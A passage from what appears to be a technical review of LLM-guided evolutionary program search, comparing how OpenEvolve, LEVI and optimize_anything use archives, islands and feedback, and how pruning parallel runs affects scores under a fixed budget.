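The systems also use their archives differently. The OpenEvolve designs use MAP-Elites to select extra programs that are shown to the model as inspiration, while LEVI draws the parents from its grid. An unusual program can therefore have descendants of its own in LEVI, whereas a program shown as inspiration may have no effect if the model just edits the main parent.

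Whether islands help also depends on how many outputs a run has. Runs with the largest model had only 160, so five islands would get 32 each. That may be too few for any island to develop a new approach, and islands benefit from each other's work only when they exchange programs. Runs with the two smallest models had 1,600 outputs, but a small model may need more attempts to make any progress.

Finally, the problems may differ in how many good approaches they have. LEVI's results on transaction scheduling look much like the larger study's, since better descriptors didn't help where one family of programs was enough. Both studies measure a search by its best program, so neither shows whether a fuller archive gives a designer better alternatives.

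Differences in feedback can also be mistaken for differences in selection. Agrawal and colleagues compared optimize_anything with OpenEvolve on packing 26 circles, with the same model for both. Their system scored 2.636 after 63 evaluations, while OpenEvolve scored 2.458 after 100 and 2.631 after 200. But in a separate test without detailed feedback, such as which circles overlapped, their system reached only 94% of its best score. That is close to OpenEvolve's score after 100 evaluations, so the feedback may explain much of the lead.

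Someone who doesn't know which search design suits a problem can start several and drop the weak ones. Gupta and colleagues found that scores halfway through a run predicted final scores, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on 11 of the 12 combinations. They used their stored runs to simulate several ways of spending a budget equal to five full runs.

| How to spend the budget | Average best score |
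|---|---|
| One design chosen at random, five runs | 82.5% |
| The simplest design, five runs | 84.4% |
| Five designs chosen at random, one run each | 84.5% |
| Twelve runs, cut to five, then two, then one | 85.8% |

The last method cuts runs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. It devotes the budget to variety early, when the designer knows least, and to the leading run later. The gain over the simplest design is small on average and uneven. On a problem about placing points to avoid small triangles, the score rose from 24.5% to 35.1% with the smallest model but fell from 56.1% to 52.4% with the next-smallest. The fall may have happened because the cuts removed runs that would have improved late.
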